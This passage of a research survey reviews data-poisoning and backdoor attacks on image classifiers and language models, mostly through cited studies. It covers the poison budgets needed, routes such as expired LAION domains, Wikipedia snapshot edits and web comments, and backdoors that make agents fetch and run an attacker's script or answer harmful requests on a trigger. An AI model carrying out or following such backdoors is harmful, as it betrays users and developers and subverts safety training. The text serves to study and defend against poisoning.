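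With 300 poisoned pairs, this effect stayed almost constant as clean data expanded the dataset from 50,000 to three million images, although the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, it held at sizes up to one million images but weakened at two and three million. All the models trained for 30 passes over the data, so each poisoned pair appeared the same number of times regardless of dataset size.

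The best position for the trigger also depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a trigger that always appeared in the same corner had a clear effect, while one in random positions had almost none. With more than about 300 pairs, random positions produced a much stronger backdoor, which also worked wherever the trigger appeared. Uniform poisoned records start to affect the model with fewer examples, but varied records teach it a more general association once there are enough of them.

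Larger models were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with one million parameters, worked in some training runs of a model with five million, and always worked in a model with about 30 million.

Previous clean-label attacks typically needed about 1% of the training data. Much of the difference arises because whoever posts an image on the web can also write its caption. Chen and colleagues had needed only five mislabelled copies of a photograph to fool a face recognition system, but someone had to let those false labels into the dataset. Carlini and Terzis point out that manual review would defeat the purpose of datasets built from captioned web images, which are large and cheap because nobody reviews them. Labelling ImageNet cost an estimated several million dollars. Developers do remove duplicate images automatically, but only to tidy the data, and an attacker can vary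 the copies, as spammers do.

### Buying a place in the dataset

An attacker still has to get the poisoned records into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. The first targets collections such as LAION-400M, which provide a list of web addresses and captions and leave users to download the images themselves. Some of the domains later expire, and anyone who buys one can put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the collection afterwards receives the new image.

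They estimate that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would cost about $60. The backdoor experiment used the same rate, but 0.01% of 400 million images is 40,000, more than a hundred times the number that worked in that experiment. The attacker cannot use all of them equally well, because the list already contains the captions. An attacker who buys the addresses can replace the images but not the captions, and so needs addresses whose captions name the right class.

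The second way targets Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its text. An attacker who can predict when Wikipedia will copy a page for the snapshot can edit the page just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain it.

A publisher can guard against replaced images by storing a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Users then discard any download that doesn't match. This also discards images that website owners have merely resized or compressed, and it doesn't catch images that were already poisoned when the publisher hashed them. A Wikipedia snapshot could leave out edits too recent for anyone to have checked, but a bad edit that nobody notices would still get in.

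### Easy and hard targets

Most tests of targeted poisoning average the success rate over randomly chosen images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how the rate varied between combinations of image and wrong label. They applied gradient matching, with a 1% budget, to 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes, tried all nine wrong labels for each, and trained eight networks for every combination. The average success rate was 79%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack worked on all eight networks in 59% of combinations and on three or fewer in 17%.

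Shafahi and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2018. With 50 poisoned images, their attack succeeded on 70% of the aeroplanes that the network classified least confidently, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

Xu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the difficulty without running an attack. Their main predictor, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), measures how consistently networks classify an image correctly while they train on clean data:

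EPA = (number of correct classifications of the image) / (M × N)

Here M is the number of networks, each trained from a different random start, and N is the number of passes through the data, with one check after each pass. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 networks and 40 passes, or 4,000 checks per image. An image that nearly every network classifies correctly from early on has an EPA close to 1. A lower value means the image's classification keeps changing or is usually wrong, which suggests a small disturbance could change it.

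For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. Photographs of dogs were easy to attack with a 1% budget whatever their EPA, so Xu and colleagues used them to test smaller budgets:

| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Success, high EPA | Success, low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 375 | 0.75% | 96% | 100% |
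| 250 | 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 125 | 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

An attacker with 125 poisoned images thus succeeded almost every time against the easy dogs and little more than half the time against the hard ones. Larger budgets didn't always close this gap. In another test on ten high-EPA images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%, even though 5% of CIFAR-10 equals half a class.

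The confidence of a fully trained network is a poor substitute for EPA. In one comparison, networks were on average at least 99.8% confident about each of two groups of aeroplane images after training, but the attack succeeded on 47% of the group with high EPA and 91% of the group with lower EPA. Only the networks' classifications of the images during training revealed the difference.

EPA works best for images with very high or very low EPA. Among 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so EPA explained about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51. On TinyImageNet, EPA did not rank the targets consistently, and in one test the images with the lowest EPA were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn the classes well.

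Some of the apparent successes on low-EPA images may also be ordinary mistakes. Across all ten classes, a clean network already gave the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations when they compared wrong labels with one another, but apparently not when they compared high-EPA images with low-EPA ones.

The choice of wrong label also affects the attack's success. For ships, average success ranged from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest. EPA cannot predict this difference because it does not depend on the attacker's label. Xu and colleagues therefore also moved a clean network's parameters in the direction that training on the target with the wrong label would move them, and measured the smallest step that changed the target's classification. In eight of the ten classes, this step was longer on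 average for the hardest label than for the easiest.

Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets and that defenders give extra protection to the easiest. An attacker who can choose among many images will pick an easy one, so the average understates the danger. An attacker who must target one particular photograph may need several times the average budget, or fail with every budget tested.

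## 250 documents in a language model's pretraining data

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers then turn the model into an assistant or agent through post-training, which uses much smaller datasets that they select and check. Outsiders can rarely access the post-training data, but anyone can put text on the web.

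Researchers at first assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the pretraining text. In most experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker 0.1% of the tokens. They considered this realistic because an attacker could alter more than that through Wikipedia alone. By an earlier estimate, someone who times edits to Wikipedia's snapshots could alter at least 6.5% of its text. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model, so such an attacker could alter almost 0.3% of that data. At 0.1%, an attacker needs a billion tokens for every trillion in the dataset. Developers train larger models on more text, so under this assumption larger models are harder to poison.

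Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested four attacks. The simplest made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. For this attack, they also tried smaller shares of poisoned data, and the backdoor clearly worked when the share was at least 0.001%. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens. The experiments therefore could not separate the effect of the share of poisoned data from that of the amount.

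### The same 250 documents at four model sizes

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while varying the amount of clean text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

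The backdoor was again meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The random tokens differed between documents, so the documents shared only the trigger and the switch from ordinary text to gibberish. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens for all 250.

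To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote. If a continuation has n tokens, and the i-th token had probability pᵢ given the text before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

Perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1/20, and 400 if every token has a probability of 1/400. Ordinary continuations from these models scored below about 50. Gibberish scores much higher because the preceding text doesn't make the next token likely. Souly and colleagues judged that the text had visibly deteriorated once the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

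By this measure, 100 documents failed at every model size and 250 worked at every size. The table shows the results for 250. Its last two columns are approximate because they come from curves published by Anthropic, a partner in the study and the AI company that develops the Claude models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor appeared | Final increase in perplexity |
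|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model's backdoor appeared last and was the weakest, even though its poisoning rate was about 22 times that of the largest model. If clean text diluted the poison, the smallest model should have had the strongest backdoor. With 500 documents, the four models' curves nearly coincided. All began to rise about a quarter of the way through training, when the models had seen about 125 poisoned documents, and ended between 355 and 460.

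These counts also suggest why 100 documents failed, because in the successful runs the backdoor seldom appeared before the model had seen more than 100. The result roughly agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues, although their poisoned documents were shorter and they tested the models after post-training. A million poisoned tokens were clearly enough in their study, while in this one 420,000 were enough and 168,000 were not. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text would have supplied 260 million tokens, about 600 times the 420,000 that were enough.

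### More data or a larger model

In the main runs, the larger models also trained on more clean text, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The extra text may have diluted the poison, while the larger models, which generally learn from fewer examples, may have needed less of it.

The runs with half and double the data changed the amount of text but not the model. The 600-million-parameter model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and in each case the backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents. The 2-billion-parameter model trained on 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens, and its backdoor appeared after about 100 to 200. Quadrupling the clean text did not visibly change the range for either model.

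The same runs allow a rough comparison of model sizes, because the smaller model with double data and the larger one with half its usual data were trained on similar amounts of clean text (24 billion and 20 billion tokens). The larger model needed somewhat fewer poisoned documents, but the ranges overlap, and Souly and colleagues did not vary the amount of data for the two largest models.

The trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so its effect resembles that of the odd word in the ridge regression example, at least if the penalty does not grow with the dataset. The 250-document result applies only to backdoors. For general loss of quality, Halder and colleagues found that the damage depends on the poisoning rate.

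### Poisoned records in the same batch

To look more closely at the training process, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from many points in training. Anyone can load a checkpoint and continue training from there. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and added poisoned records.

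This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. In each poisoned record, the researchers inserted the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, so the model had to learn a specific change of behaviour while remaining coherent. They could also test for the switch during pretraining. This is difficult for a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, because a model without safety training often continues harmful text anyway.

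The researchers measured how often the model switched to German after the trigger, how often it stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a similar phrase. The last measure, called near-trigger accuracy, shows whether the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger.

In one set of runs, Pythia models were trained for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Each step used one batch of 1,024 records, so a run included between about 300 and 15,000 poisoned records. Models that had been trained on the same number of poisoned records had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate.

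Another set of experiments varied the share of poisoned records in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and, separately, how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). At a given share, the attack needed the same number of poisoned records at all three frequencies. It needed more poisoned records in total when a larger share of each poisoned batch was poisoned.

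Souly and colleagues found that batches at 50% density needed slightly fewer steps than batches at 10% density, although each contained five times as many poisoned records (512 compared with about 102). If only the number of poisoned records mattered, the denser batches would have needed a fifth as many steps. The result is closer to what would happen if only the number of steps mattered, in which case both densities would need the same number.

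They suggested that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this idea further. The idea fits how batches work. If a batch contains 512 similar poisoned records instead of 102, the average gradient points more strongly in the direction the attacker wants, but the model still takes only one step, and common training methods limit the size of that step. The next poisoned batch then produces a new gradient based on the errors the updated model still makes.

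The density of poisoned documents within a batch would rarely matter in a real attack. With batches the size of Pythia's, about 2.1 million tokens, 12 billion training tokens fill about 5,700 batches and 260 billion fill about 124,000. Nearly all of 250 randomly placed documents would therefore land in separate batches and affect different training steps. Density could matter if the attacker used a single very long page. Anthropic remarks that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the dataset can make it bigger. If the developer's software splits the page and scatters the pieces, they should work much like separate documents. If the pieces stay together in one batch, the Pythia results suggest they would be less effective.

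Souly and colleagues also varied how much clean text the model had seen before the poison. They resumed Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using the same learning rate (the setting that scales each step), and trained it on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned records. From all three starting points, the attack succeeded most of the time after four batches. A formula that they fitted to the Pythia results has no term for the amount of clean data:

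attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

Here b appears to be the number of fully poisoned batches. If so, the formula gives a success rate of 0.5% before any poison, 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

### Clean training after the poison

A backdoor fades if the model keeps training on clean data. Once the attack on Pythia succeeded almost every time, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. The rate of decline depended on the density and frequency of the earlier poison, but not in any simple way. Of the three mixtures they compared, one produced a backdoor that weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

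In a separate run, the researchers inserted five fully poisoned batches after batch 142,000 and then completed Pythia's normal training. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount, so the decline was quick at first and then very slow.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that resembled the trigger. It soon went back to handling almost 100% of these phrases correctly, while the backdoor itself faded slowly. A developer testing odd phrases would therefore have been more likely to notice the problem right after the poisoning than later. The model's scores on eight standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

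### Poison in web comments

A count of 250 documents refers to those that reach the final dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many pages an attacker would have to target to achieve this by posting comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. They then simulated the rest of the process by replacing existing comments with poison in saved copies of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers had used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product of the three:

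0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would therefore need to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, they did not post on live websites, and they acknowledge that defences against bots could make injection harder than they assumed.

The comparison with 250 documents also favors the attacker, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens in one of the documents that Souly and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues did not test whether 250 comments could create a backdoor.

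Graf and colleagues did test a different effect of such comments on small models. The comments praised one company over a competitor, without a trigger. For each of three pairs of companies, they inserted 40 short texts, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

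At a rate of 0.1%, the poison raised this preference by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. At 0.001%, the increase grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. The larger models also trained on more text, so at the same rate they saw more poison. Converting the rates to token counts allows a comparison between models that saw similar amounts:

| Parameters | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
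|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2,600,000 | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2,800,000 | 17.6 |

The match is close in two of the three pairs, even though the poisoning rates differ tenfold. So the amount of poison seems to matter more than its share here too, where the clean text must often mention both companies. However, the experiment wasn't designed to separate amount from share, and model size changes along with the amount of text.

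### What post-training removes

Souly and colleagues did not post-train their 72 gibberish models, and both of their pretraining backdoors were simple. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough to backdoor models above 13 billion parameters or to produce more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training.

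Souly and colleagues tested a simple substitute for safety training on Pythia. They treated German answers as the harmful behaviour and trained the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may not have such examples.

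Zhang and colleagues had used more realistic post-training in 2024. They first trained their models on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. With 0.1% poison, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

- The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the models behaved normally.
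- A second trigger made the model repeat the text it had been given, which could expose confidential instructions. In all but the smallest model, it revealed more of the text than a handwritten request for it did.
- Poison without a trigger made the models favour particular products or false facts.

The fourth attack was meant to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. After post-training, these models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. One likely reason is that safety training includes many harmful requests paired with safe answers, which counteracts this backdoor, while ordinary post-training data contain little that would counteract the gibberish backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complex pattern. They contrast their result with experiments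 in which safety training failed to remove backdoors from Anthropic's models, but those researchers had used large amounts of poisoned data to plant the backdoors after pretraining.

In the experiments on company preferences, Graf and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on data without poison. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the increase in preference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the model with 65 million parameters, and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the model with 1.3 billion. The smallest model thus kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. When the poison looked more like ordinary text because it had no question and answer labels, the largest model showed no measurable effect after SFT.

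### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through a complete training process. The models were agents that carry out a user's request by writing commands for the computer to run. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to write a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

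Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages:

1. SFT used about 128,500 examples, half of them on command-line tasks, and about 15,000 further examples of safe answers.
2. DPO used about 9,400 pairs of answers to improve safety.
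3. Reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks that a program could check automatically.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Demonstrations imitated a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the attacker's command. Declarations stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system was supposed to work, for instance in a note about a software change. Both designs varied the topics and styles widely, so the documents had little in common except that link.

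They also used two types of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. A user's own request can contain such a path, so the attacker need not do anything once the agent is in use.

The main measure counts a prompt as a success if the agent writes the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. The table shows averages over three training runs, after all three stages of post-training. The fourth column gives the success rate for a single attempt.

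| Trigger | Parameters | Declarations, 32 attempts | Declarations, single attempt | Demonstrations, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% |

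Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), generally made it stronger. With declarations and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the largest model over 32 attempts was 30% after pretraining and 92% after SFT, and it hardly changed after that. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model can't apply the association when users address the agent until SFT has taught it the format they use.

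To check that the trigger caused the behaviour, the researchers tested prompts without it. After post-training, the poisoned agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of responses to these prompts, and agents trained without poison never wrote it. The poison barely changed ordinary performance. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

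Declarations did far better than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something the model treats as a fact, which post-training doesn't contradict. The number of documents may also have differed. If each combination of topic and style produced one document, the same number of tokens made 500,000 declarations and 200,000 demonstrations. The declarations would then have had more separate training steps, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap between 93% and 3%.

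The two triggers are harder to compare, because Hu and colleagues tested them on different tasks. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, and at least one asked for a remote setup script. The prompts with the rare string excluded requests to download or install anything. An agent is more likely to run a script from the internet when the task already calls for one, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. Still, the file-path backdoor did generalize to new paths. In the largest model after SFT, it succeeded on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poisoned documents.

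Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, from 24% to 84% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and the file-path trigger. The averages still rose with model size for both triggers, which Hu and colleagues see as a warning about much larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after SFT. Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern, except that the attack that reveals the model's instructions worked better on larger models. The studies differ in the planted behaviour, the poison and the post-training, so they don't settle whether larger models retain more.

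### Smaller budgets for the agent backdoor

To find out how much poison the agent backdoor needs, Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate for the largest model, using declarations and the rare-string trigger. They could afford only one training run per rate. The documents averaged about 200 tokens, and the table shows the success rate over 32 attempts:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
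|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | about 500,000 | 22.5% | 24.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

All three runs used a dataset of 100 billion tokens, so the rate and the count fell together, and either could explain the drop from 20.0% to 0.8%. The last row has about as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, spread over ten times as many documents.

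The backdoor barely survives at 0.0005%, although Hu and colleagues stress that it survives at all. The agent wrote the attacker's command at least once for 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in about 22 of 32,000 individual responses (0.07%). It never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But the success rate after reinforcement learning was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance variation between runs.

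In a few further runs they gave each model a dataset suited to its size, as Souly and colleagues had done. These datasets contained 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. The table includes the 4-billion-parameter runs from above for comparison, and again shows success over 32 attempts after all of the post-training:

| Trigger | Parameters | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
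| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| File path | 4 billion | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

The attack failed in every tested case with 250 documents, so 250 is not a general threshold for language models. This is consistent with the gibberish result, because 250 of these shorter documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, the planted behaviour is more complex, and the agents had gone through post-training.

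The runs with 50,000 documents do not show a constant threshold either. The success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, so it followed neither model size nor the poisoning rate. In the main experiments, the middle model had reached at most 9.4% with ten times as much poison. Because results differ so much between runs, a single run per setting is weak evidence of how the number of documents an attack needs grows with the dataset.

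The gap between the document counts tested is especially wide for the file-path trigger, which was by far the more successful at 0.1%. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this trigger never worked with 250 documents and worked on 93% of prompts with about 500,000. Hu and colleagues tested no counts in between.

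## Fine-tuning and user feedback: how many examples each behaviour needs

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to last through all the training that follows. An attacker who poisons the smaller post-training datasets avoids most of that training, but outsiders have fewer ways to add records to these datasets.

### Who can add examples

Developers write the prompts and answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) themselves, pay contractors for them, generate them with other models or download public collections. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, although researchers have studied the feasibility of this less closely than that of attacks through web pages. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two other routes into coding agents: poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints. An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint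 controls the whole fine-tuning process and can use any number of poisoned examples, so the number needed matters much more to an attacker who slips examples into another developer's dataset.

Preference training uses comparisons. A rater sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

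P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

so if A scores two points more than B, the rater should prefer it 88% of the time. The assistant then learns to write answers that score well. DPO skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons themselves. Anyone who ranks answers for the developer can poison either method. If the developer also trains on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in a chat product, so can any user.

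### Rankings and votes

Early studies gave very different budgets for these stages. According to Souly and colleagues, Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that 100 poisoned instruction examples were enough to make T5, an older language model, treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. In the same year, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the comparisons used in RLHF and needed to control around 5% of them, which would be 5,000 in a set of 100,000. Their backdoor was more ambitious because its trigger was meant to make the model answer any harmful request.

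Preference data also influence the assistant less directly than SFT data. The reward model must first learn to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present. Then, during reinforcement learning, the assistant must receive a prompt containing the trigger, write a harmful answer and get the high score. A poisoned SFT example already contains the harmful answer. This probably explains part of the difference in budgets, but the two studies also used different models and behaviours. As Souly and colleagues note, earlier studies of post-training did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only the poisoning rate. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show how many comparisons an attacker would need in a larger dataset.

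*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) considers an attacker with even less access, a single user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker prompts the model to produce a chosen answer, then votes for it. After training on the votes, the model became more likely to give that answer to other users, whose prompts contained nothing malicious. The attack could add invented facts and make the model write less secure code. It depends on the developer training on votes without much checking. Limiting how much each account can contribute might help, as a similar limit did against data poisoning in federated learning.

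### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues tested in fine-tuning what they had tested in pretraining, whether extra clean data protect a model against a fixed number of poisoned records. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that has already had safety training. The backdoor was supposed to make it answer harmful requests when they included the trigger. Each fine-tuning dataset contained three kinds of example:

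- ordinary instructions with helpful answers
- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals
- harmful requests with the trigger, followed by harmful answers

Only the last kind was poisoned, and each dataset contained as many refusals as poisoned examples. A dataset of 10,000 with 50 poisoned examples, for instance, also had 50 refusals and 9,900 ordinary instructions. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers trained for one pass through the data in batches of 32 and repeated each setting five times.

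When they shuffled the poisoned examples among the clean ones, the success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The formula they fitted to the results is

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. The number needed for a given success rate can be calculated from it:

| Success rate | Poisoned examples in 1,000 | Poisoned examples in 100,000 |
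|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 20 |
| 80% | 30 | 34 |

The attacker thus needs only three or four more examples for a dataset a hundred times as large. The formula is rough, though, because it can't give a success rate above 86%, and one model trained with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger.

The result is less surprising given that nearly all of the added clean data was ordinary instructions, which have little to do with whether the model should refuse a harmful request. The refusals are more relevant, but their number rose and fell with the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer added many more refusals.

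Souly and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but this model needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish details of its fine-tuning method.

They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the backdoor they had used in pretraining, which makes the model switch from English to German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Most settings at the largest dataset size were run only once. The formula fitted to these results is less reliable than the one for Llama. As printed, it predicts an 80% success rate with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the reported range.

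Ordinary tests would not have exposed the Llama backdoor. The model trained with 100 poisoned examples refused every harmful request without the trigger, and 93% of those containing a phrase similar to the trigger. It answered 75% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 95% for the original model and 50% for a model fine-tuned without poison. The three models ranked in the same order on two other knowledge tests. Souly and colleagues attribute some of the decline to the models' difficulty with the multiple-choice format, which the fine-tuning data lacked. They suspect that the poisoned model did better than the clean one because its training data were more varied.

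### The order of the examples

The fixed count of poisoned examples holds when the fine-tuning data is shuffled. The amount of clean data mattered more when Souly and colleagues moved all the examples about harmful requests, both poisoned answers and refusals, to the start or end of fine-tuning.

Poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective because the ordinary instructions that followed gradually removed the backdoor, even though they contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests. After 100,000 ordinary instructions, the attack's success rate was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples had come first.

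Putting the poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning worked well with 100 or more. It failed with 20, although 20 at the start had some lasting effect. This surprised the researchers, since no later training could have weakened the poison at the end. They suggest that training on ordinary instructions first makes the behaviour harder to learn. In support of this, poisoning at the end took fewer examples after 1,000 ordinary examples than after 10,000.

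Many developers reduce the learning rate as training proceeds. When Souly and colleagues did this, poisoned examples placed at the end of training became ineffective because the model was by then changing too little to learn from them. Poisoned examples shuffled in with the rest of the data worked about as well as before. An outside attacker usually can't choose the order of the data, but developers normally shuffle it, which helps the attacker.

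Clean examples that directly oppose the backdoor weaken it much faster. Souly and colleagues started with two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German, one from 90 and the other from 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. They then fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples, roughly as many as it took to plant the backdoor, reduced the success rate to below 30%, though not to zero.

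### An agent backdoor that needs about a thousand

A more complicated behaviour needed far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. The poisoned examples taught it to take an extra action, chosen by the attacker, when the trigger was present. Across 161 training runs, each with two passes through the data, the researchers used from 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and from 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of 1,000 test prompts containing the trigger.

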